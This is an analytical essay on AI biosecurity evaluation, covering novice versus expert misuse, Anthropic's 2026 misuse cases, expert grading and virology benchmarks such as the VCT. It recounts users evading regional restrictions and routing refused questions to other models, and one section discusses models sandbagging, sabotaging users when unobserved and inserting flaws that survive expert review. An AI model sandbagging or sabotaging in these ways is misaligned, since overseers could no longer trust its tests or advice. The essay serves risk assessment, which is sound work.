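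With the populations in the table, experts as a group and novices as a group would then each add about 0.008 successes. Each expert gains hundreds of times as much as each novice, but there are hundreds of times as many novices. If novices had only a 30% chance at each step, they would add about 0.0001 successes, and experts would add nearly 70 times as many. A model that helps with only a few steps may therefore add risk mainly through experts, and through novices as well once it can help with most steps. A developer who measures only how much a model helps novices could miss the earlier risk from experts.

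Past attacks are also a reason to watch trained people. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included university-trained scientists, killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried and failed to use biological agents. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008 before any trial, and Amodei writes only that he "seems to have orchestrated" the attacks.

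Less skilled attackers have done less harm. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in 1984, followers of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella. Many people fell ill, but nobody died.

These cases are what we would expect if the argument for starting with novices is right. If only trained people could carry out a serious attack before AI, then the serious attackers of the past would be trained people, however many novices wanted to do the same. The cases therefore don't establish that experts are the main danger, because they only show who could attack without a model, and the question is how a model would change that.

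The record bears on how common intent is among experts. At one in a million, a pool of 30,000 experts would contain 0.03 people with intent, so even one attacker would be surprising. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the true rate may be higher. If it were one in 30,000, the pool would contain one person with intent, and raising that person's chance of success from 10% to 20% would add 0.1 expected successes, the same number the novices add in the first row of the table. A single case is very weak evidence for any rate, and far more than 30,000 people have worked in the field over the decades. Still, the argument for setting the first threshold at novices depends more on the claim that experts rarely have intent than it first appears to.

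Aum Shinrikyo also shows that the argument simplifies by treating each attacker as one person who needs both intent and ability. In an organisation, some people can supply the intent and others the ability. A malicious group that has recruited scientists can therefore use expert-level help, while a group that has failed to recruit any could use a model in their place.

States are the extreme case, because they can hire as many experts as they need. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, as saying that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. He wants AI companies to deny those countries' researchers access to the most capable models. The scientists in such a programme need not intend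 harm themselves. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive science. The stable, career-minded scientists Amodei describes are therefore little protection when their employer intends harm.

### Five cases from September 2026

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes everyone involved as "working scientists" and says Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. The company withholds their names, institutions and countries.

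- In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The work was to take place at a military research institute. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, whose developer later sent the questions that Claude would refuse to other companies' models.
- In the second, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judged that they gave limited, mostly clerical help.
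- In the third, a customer of a reseller had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It concerned how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system, and the filters did not block it.
- The last two cases involved separate state-supported projects on toxins, both presented largely as medical research. In one of them, the researcher told Claude to keep some descriptions deliberately vague in progress reports.

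Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, states as fact that the research was for weapons, which Anthropic left open. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could determine from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The researchers had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, which might suggest a wish for secrecy, but Koblentz and another specialist both pointed out that ordinary scientists in a blocked country would also have reason to do this, because they want the same tools as their colleagues elsewhere.

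The fact that all five cases involved scientists is limited evidence for watching experts first, because of how Anthropic found and chose the cases. The company describes them as its most notable cases, not typical ones. It also reports a separate 30-day sweep that found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But that sweep covered activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", so it would mostly find scientists regardless of what novices were doing elsewhere.

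The sample also excludes users who never aroused suspicion and people who used another company's model or one they had downloaded, since Anthropic cannot report on them. Anthropic doesn't say how many novices asked for dangerous help and gave up when a filter refused. Without those numbers, we can't estimate the ratio of malicious experts to malicious novices from five cases out of five, and those cases don't establish that any expert was malicious.

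The cases do show that trained scientists want these models for research with dangerous uses, and that some will go to considerable lengths to get access. The two toxin projects went largely unimpeded. Anthropic says this was by design, because the filter exists to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. If either researcher had been malicious, a filter built for the novice threshold would have offered little protection.

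### More than one trigger

The natural reply is that a developer can set the first threshold at novices and still test for help to experts. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a second, higher threshold. On this view, the argument from numbers is only about which danger should trigger the first set of stronger safeguards.

Starting with novices is also practical because safeguards against them disrupt legitimate work less. Few people without laboratory experience have a legitimate need for detailed advice on dangerous pathogens, so refusing them does little damage, whereas refusing experts obstructs vaccine research and much other work. If one expert in a million intends to cause harm, a rule that blocks all experts obstructs 999,999 legitimate ones for each person it is meant to stop.

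Anthropic has moved towards adding protections against skilled users. It says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it aimed its safeguards mostly at novices. It can no longer say this about its newest models, and has restricted their answers to a wide range of biological questions as a precaution. The company now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Weber also wants to limit access to trusted researchers.

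Trusted access partly addresses the concern about experts, but it works better against some than others. Checking a user's employer could exclude a scientist in a hostile state's laboratory, but it would probably not have excluded Ivins, who worked for the US Army on defence against the agent used in the letters. To catch someone like him, a developer has to monitor what approved users do with the model. Anthropic's policy includes continued monitoring of users who are exempt from its filters.

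## The argument that danger arrives while experts can still judge

A beginner who tries to make a known weapon mostly lacks knowledge and skills that trained scientists already have. A model that supplies them does not have to know more than those scientists, so they should still be able to check its advice when it first becomes dangerous. In steps, the argument is:

1. Severe harm becomes more likely once novices get significant help with known threats.
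2. That help is no better than a competent specialist could give.
3. Specialists can tell good help from bad at their own level.
4. Specialists can therefore verify that a model gives such help at the time when it first matters.

If the argument is sound, developers can rely on specialists for their first serious warning and will have some time to find other ways to assess models before the models become too capable for specialists to judge.

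The nearest published version of this argument is Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He proposes that developers prepare for a model that can advise someone with a college education but no deep expertise "as effectively as a human expert in relevant domains". The advice must give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In an earlier essay for the Carnegie Endowment, he suggested that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through that marriage, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

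His proposal contains the first two premises, but he does not conclude that experts will be able to judge the model in time. He compares models with human experts because he mostly considers abilities that at least some people already have, to avoid speculating about systems that could do anything. That is a sensible way to keep a list short, but it does not mean that models will stop at the human level. OpenAI's Tier 2 also compares the model with experts, but neither comparison is evidence that experts will still match a model that reaches the threshold.

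### Where the danger starts

Helping novices may not raise the risk of severe harm if something other than a lack of advice holds them back. Karnofsky points out that the risk also depends on how well society restricts access to key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. It also acknowledges that OpenAI's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

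Trials with harmless stand-in tasks can test part of this premise. It looks doubtful if novices with excellent advice still cannot finish the tasks or obtain ordinary supplies for them, and it gains support if they finish more often than novices without advice. No trial with volunteers can measure how many people would try to make a biological weapon.

The danger might also start earlier, when models help experts. Other specialists could probably still judge that help if a developer asked them to, because with a known agent, someone has usually already mastered the stage where the experts were stuck.

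### What a novice needs from an adviser

A novice needs more from an adviser than an expert does, because she may not know which question to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason strong results on written tests may not carry over to laboratory work. In one of their laboratory tasks, people with a model first requested materials sooner than people without one, but they requested the right materials about as often.

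An example with invented figures shows how much it matters whether the user can catch mistakes. Suppose a plan has ten points and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is about 11%. An expert who corrects three in four of the mistakes raises the accuracy on each point to 95%, and the chance that the whole plan is right to about 60%. A novice who catches no mistakes would need a model that is right 95% of the time on each point to do as well.

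Novices need more complete and explicit help than experts do, but a competent specialist could still provide it. A good supervisor already answers questions that a student has not thought to ask. OpenAI relies on this difference between novices and experts in its safeguards. It trains its models to give the general public high-level insights that support experts, while leaving out the detail that a novice would need and a specialist could supply.

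A bigger problem for the premise is that making a weapon involves several fields, and hardly anyone is competent in all of them. Karnofsky allows for this by describing the model as a substitute for an expert adviser "or set of advisers". A safer claim would therefore be that the model's help is no better than a small panel of specialists could give. Judging that help would also take a panel, since each specialist can vouch for only part of it, and the panel could miss mistakes where their fields meet.

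A novice can manage with less than specialist-level help because he can try many times. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give him an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Hong and colleagues allowed their participants unlimited attempts at each task.

Persistence helps mainly when the novice can tell where an attempt went wrong. If a procedure has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, someone who can check each step before moving on, and repeat it if it failed, needs an average of 20 tries at individual steps. Someone who finds out only at the end whether everything worked needs an average of about 1,000 complete attempts. More attempts don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

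Where a novice's persistence can make up for mediocre advice, a model becomes dangerous while specialists are still well ahead of it. Specialists can then grade its advice more easily, but a warning level of "as good as an expert" is too high. A trial that gave novices models of different strengths would show how strong a model must be before novices start to succeed.

### A specialist on the telephone

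Suppose a biology graduate attempts a harmless procedure in a real laboratory and can talk to a virologist by phone for as long as she likes. If she succeeds where she would have failed alone, specialist-level help is enough, at least for that procedure. A second virologist listening to the call could tell whether the advice was good.

If she fails, the obstacle is something the virologist cannot pass on by telephone, such as manual skill. A model would then have to do better than the virologist or offer something a telephone call does not, perhaps a demonstration. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with and without a model both rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

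Karnofsky thinks an expert might be able to advise a novice remotely, especially if the two exchange pictures and video. He proposes a study in which some participants can consult a human expert. The Carnegie Endowment essay describes a version in which participants talk to the expert over Slack, a workplace messaging service. The transcripts would show which steps are hardest and when an expert's help matters most.

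With three large groups, such a study would directly test whether help as good as a specialist's is enough for novices. The invented figures below show successes per 100 people.

| Internet alone | Internet and a specialist | Internet and a model | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 8 | Specialist-level help is enough, and the model does not yet give it |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | The model helps about as much as a specialist |
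| 5 | 7 | 7 | Advice is not the main obstacle |
| 5 | 7 | 30 | The model gives help that a specialist cannot give remotely |

If a specialist's advice raised the success rate to 30 percent, that would support the premise. The premise would be wrong for that task if a model's advice raised the rate to 30 percent and a specialist's raised it only to 7 percent. The trial by Hong and colleagues had no group with a human adviser, so it cannot show whether the model advised badly or nobody's advice would have helped much with the task.

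### A threshold is a floor

Even if novices need only specialist-level help, the model that provides it may be far above that level, because a threshold sets a minimum for what a model can do and not a maximum. Suppose, on an invented scale, that novices start to succeed with a model at 70 and that specialists can grade models up to 100. If successive models reach 50, 80 and 110, specialists can still grade the first dangerous model, at 80. If the models go straight from 50 to 110, the first dangerous model is already too capable for specialists to grade.

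Developers can limit this overshoot by testing often and acting early. According to the Carnegie Endowment essay, Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, roughly the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic set the tests to trigger below the level of ability it was worried about, with a buffer meant to equal a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model narrowly avoided the trigger, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test without the model reaching the dangerous level. This works only if ability rises fairly steadily with compute. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and adds safety margins.

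Overshoot weakens the argument less than it seems to, because specialists only have to test a model at the floor to establish that it has reached it. They can write new questions they know the answers to, and a model far above their level should still get most of them right. But they couldn't tell how far above them it was, and they might mark an answer wrong because it was better than the one they expected.

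A model's ability can differ from how much it helps a user. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices using models with novices using only the internet, with experts, and with models working alone. On a molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49%, higher than the experts' score of about 33%, but novices using models scored only 25%. The novices' scores on this test come from only ten people, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, so they had less training than the novices described in the safety policies.

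If the same thing happens in the laboratory, models will overtake specialists before novices can get specialist-level help from them. Novices will get that help only as they become better at using models or the models become easier to use. Specialists would then no longer be able to fully judge a model by the time the danger began. More frequent testing would not fix this, because the delay comes from novices' difficulty in using the models. Specialists could still confirm that a model answers ordinary questions correctly, but they could not tell from this when novices had begun to benefit.

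Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. To refute the second premise, the models' help would have to be better than a specialist could give, and these scores don't establish that. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. A specialist who spent an afternoon with a novice might have given much better help.

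### A model that teaches better than any virologist

A model with no more expertise than virologists could still teach better than any of them. It could identify what a student has misunderstood, explain the point another way and be available at any hour for months. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, described something similar in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where it suggested that language models could act as expert laboratory assistants, "mimicking the tutoring of a more advanced scientist".

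A model could give novices better help than any specialist without knowing anything that specialists do not. Specialists could grade every sentence of its answers as correct and still miss the danger, because no single sentence would be remarkable. Experienced virologists may also have forgotten what beginners find hard. The effect of the better help would show only in what the novices could do afterwards.

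Specialists who are good at judging whether advice is accurate may therefore still misjudge how much it helps a novice. To measure that help, a developer would have to run an uplift trial. The graders would only have to check whether participants had completed the task, so they would not need to teach as well as the model.

### Advice that no virologist can explain

Suppose instead that a model recommends an odd change to a harmless procedure. Every virologist who reads the advice says the change will make no difference, but the procedure works twice as often with it. Expert graders would have marked the advice wrong, whether they relied on their own judgment or on an answer key they had written.

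Novices do not need advice like this to make a known weapon, because people already have methods they can explain, but a model might still offer it. A shortcut that spared novices the hardest manual work could help them more than any amount of ordinary explanation, and experts who did not understand the shortcut would underestimate the model.

They could still verify the advice by running the harmless procedure many times with and without the change and comparing the results. Karnofsky recommends a similar approach for abilities beyond those of human experts, such as finding software vulnerabilities far faster than people can. Evaluators can no longer ask whether the model matches an expert, so they measure how much it increases the rate of discovery. In biology this works only for harmless procedures, and specialists would have to guess whether the result applied to a dangerous agent.

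It is unclear whether specialists can tell good advice from bad even at their own level. Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, so a virologist may be able to judge advice that is somewhat better than her own. But a fluent answer with one small mistake may also fool her, even if she would never have made it herself. Zhang and colleagues write that experts are reaching the point where they can no longer reliably evaluate models.

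OpenAI reports that most people skilled at bypassing a model's safeguards know too little about biological risk to judge whether its output is harmful, while most biologists have little experience of bypassing safeguards. The company pairs people from the two groups for its most sophisticated exercises.

A direct test would mix sound advice about harmless procedures with advice that contains subtle mistakes. Specialists would grade the advice without knowing which was which, and other people would then follow each piece in the lab. The premise would have good support if the grades predicted what worked, but would be doubtful if specialists often disagreed with one another, or agreed and were wrong. Researchers would have to repeat the test as models improved, because specialists who can grade one model's advice may be unable to grade the next model's.

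### What specialists could verify

Verification has to mean something short of proof. Karnofsky suggests developers design "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, even if they are costly and difficult. In one of his examples, a model guides an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help with a real weapon, but there would be no practical test left to find out. He thinks developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability and act accordingly. A pass would give specialists enough evidence to justify safeguards, which is all the argument requires of them.

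The argument applies only to the novice threshold. At the expert threshold, the weapon is novel, so advice is harder to grade and far fewer people are qualified to grade it. Human judgment may still be useful there. A model would cross Karnofsky's tripwire for advanced weapons if it could raise state programmes to the level that a well-resourced team of top experts could reach in 2023. But the judges would have to be top experts themselves, and the argument could no longer assume that the model's help is no better than a competent specialist's.

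Specialists who verify what a model can do also learn very little about its disposition, which is how it tends to behave when it could act in more than one way. Suppose two models answer every test question correctly, but one behaves the same whether or not anybody is watching, while the other sabotages its users' work when it is unlikely to be caught. A virologist could not tell which model was which by confirming that their answers were right.

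A model's disposition can also distort tests of its ability, mostly by making it look less capable than it is. A model can withhold an answer it is able to give, but it cannot reliably give correct answers to new questions that are beyond it. Specialists can therefore trust a finding that a model has a dangerous ability whatever its disposition, but to conclude that it lacks the ability, they have to assume that it did its best.

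OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists loss of control separately from biological risk and divides it into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier may subtly underperform when instructed to. A model in the middle tier can insert subtle flaws that survive expert review. If a model did that in its biological advice, specialists could no longer tell good help from bad, even in their own fields.

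Karnofsky likewise treats protection against "rogue" AI, meaning models that seek power against their developers' wishes, as a separate task. He wrote in 2024 that the science of detecting such behaviour was young and that nobody knew when it would become reliable. Expertise in virology does not help much with that problem.

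## Tests on which models beat most virologists

Leading models now score higher on written questions about failed experiments than the specialists who might have to check their advice. The best-known evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a troubleshooting benchmark that SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published with academic colleagues in April 2025. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test. This is only limited evidence that virologists can no longer judge what models write, because the virologists worked alone and the scoring rule makes small differences look large.

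### How virologists built the test

The VCT has 322 questions. Each describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the questions cover methods that someone could misuse, along with closely related ones. The team left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Scientists use all the techniques in the test every day for beneficial research, so a high score is evidence of skill at troubleshooting but doesn't directly measure danger.

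SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged almost six years. It reports that 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, though AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number as 57. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither side knew who the other was. SecureBio then tested the questions on non-experts with web access and dropped any that the non-experts could answer. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image.

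Dropping the easy questions makes the VCT a better test of tacit knowledge, or at least of the part that people can put into words. It also makes the test unrepresentative of what a novice would ask, because the team removed questions that a web search could answer, and many of a beginner's questions are of that kind.

### Why everyone's score is low

Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model gets credit only by selecting all the correct statements and none of the incorrect ones.

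If a question has six statements and someone judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, their chance of getting the whole question right is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% per statement, it is about 53%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the score. Random guessing would get about one question in 64 right, compared with one in four on a multiple-choice test with four options.

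The virologists averaged 22.1%, and o3 scored 43.8%. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, those scores would mean getting about 78% and 87% of statements right. Mistakes probably cluster, because misreading the problem can cause several errors at once, so the true percentages are likely lower. Still, many of the virologists' wrong answers may have been nearly right, so a score of 22.1% doesn't mean that they give bad advice four times out of five.

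*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that SecureBio recommends the select-all format and that it is harder for models than single-answer or open-ended questions. The virologists answered in the same format, so it doesn't obviously favour the model. In their study of novices, Zhang and colleagues also used a more forgiving measure, the number of selections a person would have to add or remove to match the answer key. That would be a useful addition to every VCT result, since an answer with one mistake in ten statements may be nearly as helpful as a perfect one, although it could also be useless if that mistake ruins the experiment.

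### The virologists' side of the comparison

SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to the areas in which they said they were most competent. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

SecureBio ranked o3 by comparing it with each virologist only on the questions that virologist answered, so a specialist in one family of viruses couldn't lose to it merely because the test also covered others. The model's 43.8%, though, is its score on the whole test.

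Because each virologist answered only some of the questions, luck affects their scores. Someone who would average 22% on the whole test could easily score from 5% to 40% on 20 questions. The averages are therefore more reliable than the claim that a model beats a particular percentage of experts.

Half an hour is also short compared with the days a scientist may spend thinking about a failed experiment. In an earlier comparison, the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) had experts write biology questions that a web search would not answer. Leading models did about as well as PhD students who spent an hour on each question and could look up anything online. So the models' strong results aren't due only to people being rushed. But the questions were different, and PhD students are not quite the experts that the safety policies refer to.

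### What it means to beat most experts

Virologists wrote the answers, yet virologists who take the test score 22%. This is because several people settled each answer, while each person taking the test worked alone. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the expert consensus, and that leading models are surprisingly good at it. It suggests that models have learned "the wisdom of the crowd" from papers, online forums and patents.

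A group can do far better than its members. Suppose that five virologists each judge 80% of statements correctly, make their mistakes independently and take a majority vote. The group would judge about 94% of statements correctly. If each question had six statements, the group would get about 70% of questions completely right, compared with 26% for each member alone. Real colleagues share some misconceptions, so they would gain less. But a model that got 50% of questions completely right could outscore each virologist but not the group.

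That matters because scientists ask one another for help. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls that many experiments during a doctorate involved asking several colleagues for advice and showing them pictures and notes. The rule against consulting colleagues was sensible for measuring what one expert knows, but it excluded the way laboratories usually solve such problems. The VCT shows that a novice with a model may get better written advice than one virologist would give at short notice, but not that the advice would be better than a whole department's.

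Some summaries go further, such as the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, which says the results suggest that AI "has surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge". "Practical" fairly describes the questions, but nobody had to carry out an experiment, and the models surpassed only individual experts.

This suggests that one virologist is a poor judge of answers to questions this hard. She would often mark a correct answer wrong because she would have chosen differently herself. Several virologists who review each other's work are better judges, as long as the answer key they agree on is correct.

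### Scores up to late 2026

| | VCT score | Share of virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own areas | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% | 100% |

The score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *Biological weapons development* on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities. The last row comes from SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI in April 2026 with the filters on biological content switched off. The model outscored every virologist who had taken the test, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Its score of 52.0% was the highest SecureBio had recorded. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, still includes the VCT, alongside a variant called Biosecurity VCT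 and five other biology tests.

Progress looks faster on the text-only questions over a longer period. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight tests. The top score on the text-only part of the VCT more than quadrupled between models released in late 2022 and those released by April 2025.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. The VCT came out 14 months later. In *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety treat the delay as a reason for more rigorous testing before release. The delay also weakens the hope that specialists will notice a dangerous ability in time. They were able to write the questions, but not until the model had been on the market for more than a year.

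Anthropic described the VCT as saturated in May 2025 because its models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score was then 43.8%, and it is implausible that more than half the questions are unanswerable. By the same reasoning, the VCT still has room to measure progress beyond 52.0%. But a model that scored 70% would also outscore every virologist, so the human results couldn't show how much more it would help.

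### Other tests and their baselines

SecureBio has built two tests with the same design as the VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers basic laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens that a panel of experts considers especially worrying. In both, test-takers must select every correct statement. A third test, World Class Biology, has 96 open-ended questions about very rare knowledge. SecureBio built it to detect when a model could stand in for a scientist with scarce expertise, so it is more relevant to the expert threshold than to the novice one.

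Older tests come from other groups. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, wrote ProtocolQA, in which models look for errors that the question writers put into published methods. It also wrote Cloning Scenarios, a set of difficult planning problems about combining pieces of DNA. BioLP-bench, like ProtocolQA, tests troubleshooting.

| Test | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|
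| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 64.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.5% | 56.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| World Class Biology | under 15% | 53.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| ProtocolQA | about 79% | 81% (o1-preview) |
| BioLP-bench | about 38% | 36% (o1-preview) |
| Cloning Scenarios | 60% | 39.4% (near-final o1-preview) |

The last three rows are from 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Models and experts had similar scores then. Eighteen months later, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on SecureBio's tests except one specialist, who answered only two questions on World Class Biology.

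The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because the scoring and the conditions vary. The experts who took ProtocolQA could use Google. Those who took Cloning Scenarios used specialised DNA software and typically needed 10 to 60 minutes per question, and FutureHouse thinks they could have done better if they had tried harder. Some tests have no expert baseline, so a score of 69% on one of them is nearly impossible to interpret.

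Refusals make the models' scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, yet it outperformed GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. Evaluators underestimate a model's knowledge if they count refusals as wrong, but if they leave refusals out, they compare models on different questions, and the ones a model answers may be easier. Developers often avoid this problem by testing a version that refuses less, as OpenAI did when it gave SecureBio access to GPT-5.5 without filters. That is the right version to test for a dangerous ability, although most users will never have access to it.

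SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* also tested models as agents, which use tools to carry out a series of steps on a computer instead of answering one question. The comparison group was PhD biologists with at least a year's experience in molecular biology and two in coding. They averaged 24%, according to SecureBio's Ben Mueller in his section of Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. Models matched or beat the biologists on tasks based on well-documented procedures, but results were mixed on tasks that needed biological creativity. This fits the expectation that models will help with known weapons before novel ones, though a few tasks on a computer are weak evidence for it.

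### Failing an easy test, passing a hard one

If a model must be able to troubleshoot ordinary laboratory work to help a novice make a weapon, then a clear failure on a troubleshooting test shows that it can't help the novice much. A pass is much weaker evidence of danger, because the novice also needs other kinds of help, and things that no model can provide.

Some invented figures show the asymmetry. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being able to give novices dangerous help. It has a 95% chance of passing the test if it can, and a 60% chance if it can't. A fail lowers the estimated chance of danger from 20% to about 3%, while a pass raises it only to about 28%. The test becomes less informative as models improve. Once 90% of the models that can't give dangerous help pass, a pass raises the estimate from 20% to only about 21%.

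Luca Righetti applied this reasoning to OpenAI's o1-preview in a 2024 post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI had concluded that the model could not meaningfully help novices, because making a weapon takes hands-on skills that models cannot replace. It had not finished a laboratory study of this, so it cited three multiple-choice tests. Righetti argues that the tests would support OpenAI's conclusion only if passing them were clearly easier than helping a novice and o1-preview had clearly failed them.

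He finds that none of the three meets both conditions:

- On ProtocolQA, the model did about as well as experts with Google, so it had not failed.
- On a test of tacit knowledge by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, a near-final version scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no expert score. For all anyone could tell, 69% was as good as an expert.
- On Cloning Scenarios, the model did clearly worse than experts. But the questions may be harder than the work some weapons require, and other weapons don't involve that kind of work at all.

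The model also had to take Cloning Scenarios in a single attempt and without the software that the experts used, whereas a novice could have broken the problem into parts and asked the model about each one. The US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview some tools, which had no clear effect on its score, so the missing software may not have mattered much. Righetti's broader point still holds, because developers often discover how to get the best out of a model only months after its release. His complaint is that the tests couldn't show whether o1-preview was dangerous, and he doesn't claim that it was.

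Righetti wrote before the VCT existed, and the VCT addresses some of his objections by including an expert baseline and concentrating on virology. However, it is so hard that even a low score would have been weak evidence that a model wasn't dangerous. A typical virologist scores 22% and could presumably still coach a biology graduate through a good deal of laboratory work, so a model with the same score might be able to as well. The ideal test for ruling out danger is one that any competent laboratory supervisor passes easily, and today's leading models would almost certainly pass it too.

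### What Epoch AI's criticism adds

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in June 2025. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They accept that a low score is reassuring but call a high score "highly ambiguous", because benchmarks almost always leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

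They think some benchmarks are weaker than others. ProtocolQA asks a model to find an artificial mistake in a published method, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Another common benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, often reads to them like a science quiz. They consider the VCT substantially more informative than either because it focuses on practical knowledge that is hard to find, and they think that models beating experts on it lends some credibility to the claim that models could help amateurs.

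Like any written test, the VCT can't measure manual skill or show whether a person could get access to a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg regard both objections as valid but think people sometimes overstate the importance of manual skill, which virologists don't seem to rank above the other obstacles. They conclude that the companies' tests together are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but do make it hard to rule this out.

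### How the builders answer

SecureBio's team agrees with some of this. Several VCT authors gave Ho and Berg feedback on a draft, and SecureBio stresses that the test doesn't measure hazard as such. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists understanding how advances in AI translate into actual risk among the organisation's tasks for the following year.

SecureBio partly accepts the objection that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask such detailed questions, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where he gets stuck. The VCT then covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance. This is a good reason to take the test seriously as a measure of one obstacle. Like any benchmark, though, it doesn't show whether a beginner would notice that he is stuck, describe the problem well and carry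 out the advice.

Donoughe, who directed SecureBio's AI work, also thinks tacit knowledge matters less than many people believe. He bases this on his team's finding that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another and how hard it is to put their knowledge into writing. He accepts that nobody yet knows how much tacit knowledge is impossible to write down. The VCT partly supports his view, since dozens of virologists managed to write down hundreds of things that a web search could not find. But they could only contribute what they were able to write down, so the test can't measure how much they left out.

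SecureBio is developing a successor, VCT-2. It also asked some of the virologists who had worked on the original test whether a model with such scores would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not currently use language models in their work.

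## Trials that measure what novices achieve with a model

Two large studies from February 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether a model that troubleshoots better than most virologists also makes novices better at laboratory work. In one, novices with a model answered far more written questions correctly than novices with only the internet. In the other, the one large trial in a real laboratory, novices with a model finished the work no more often than those with only the internet. Both studies used models from 2025, and the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

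### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally stop hazardous answers, so blocked requests probably had little effect on the result.

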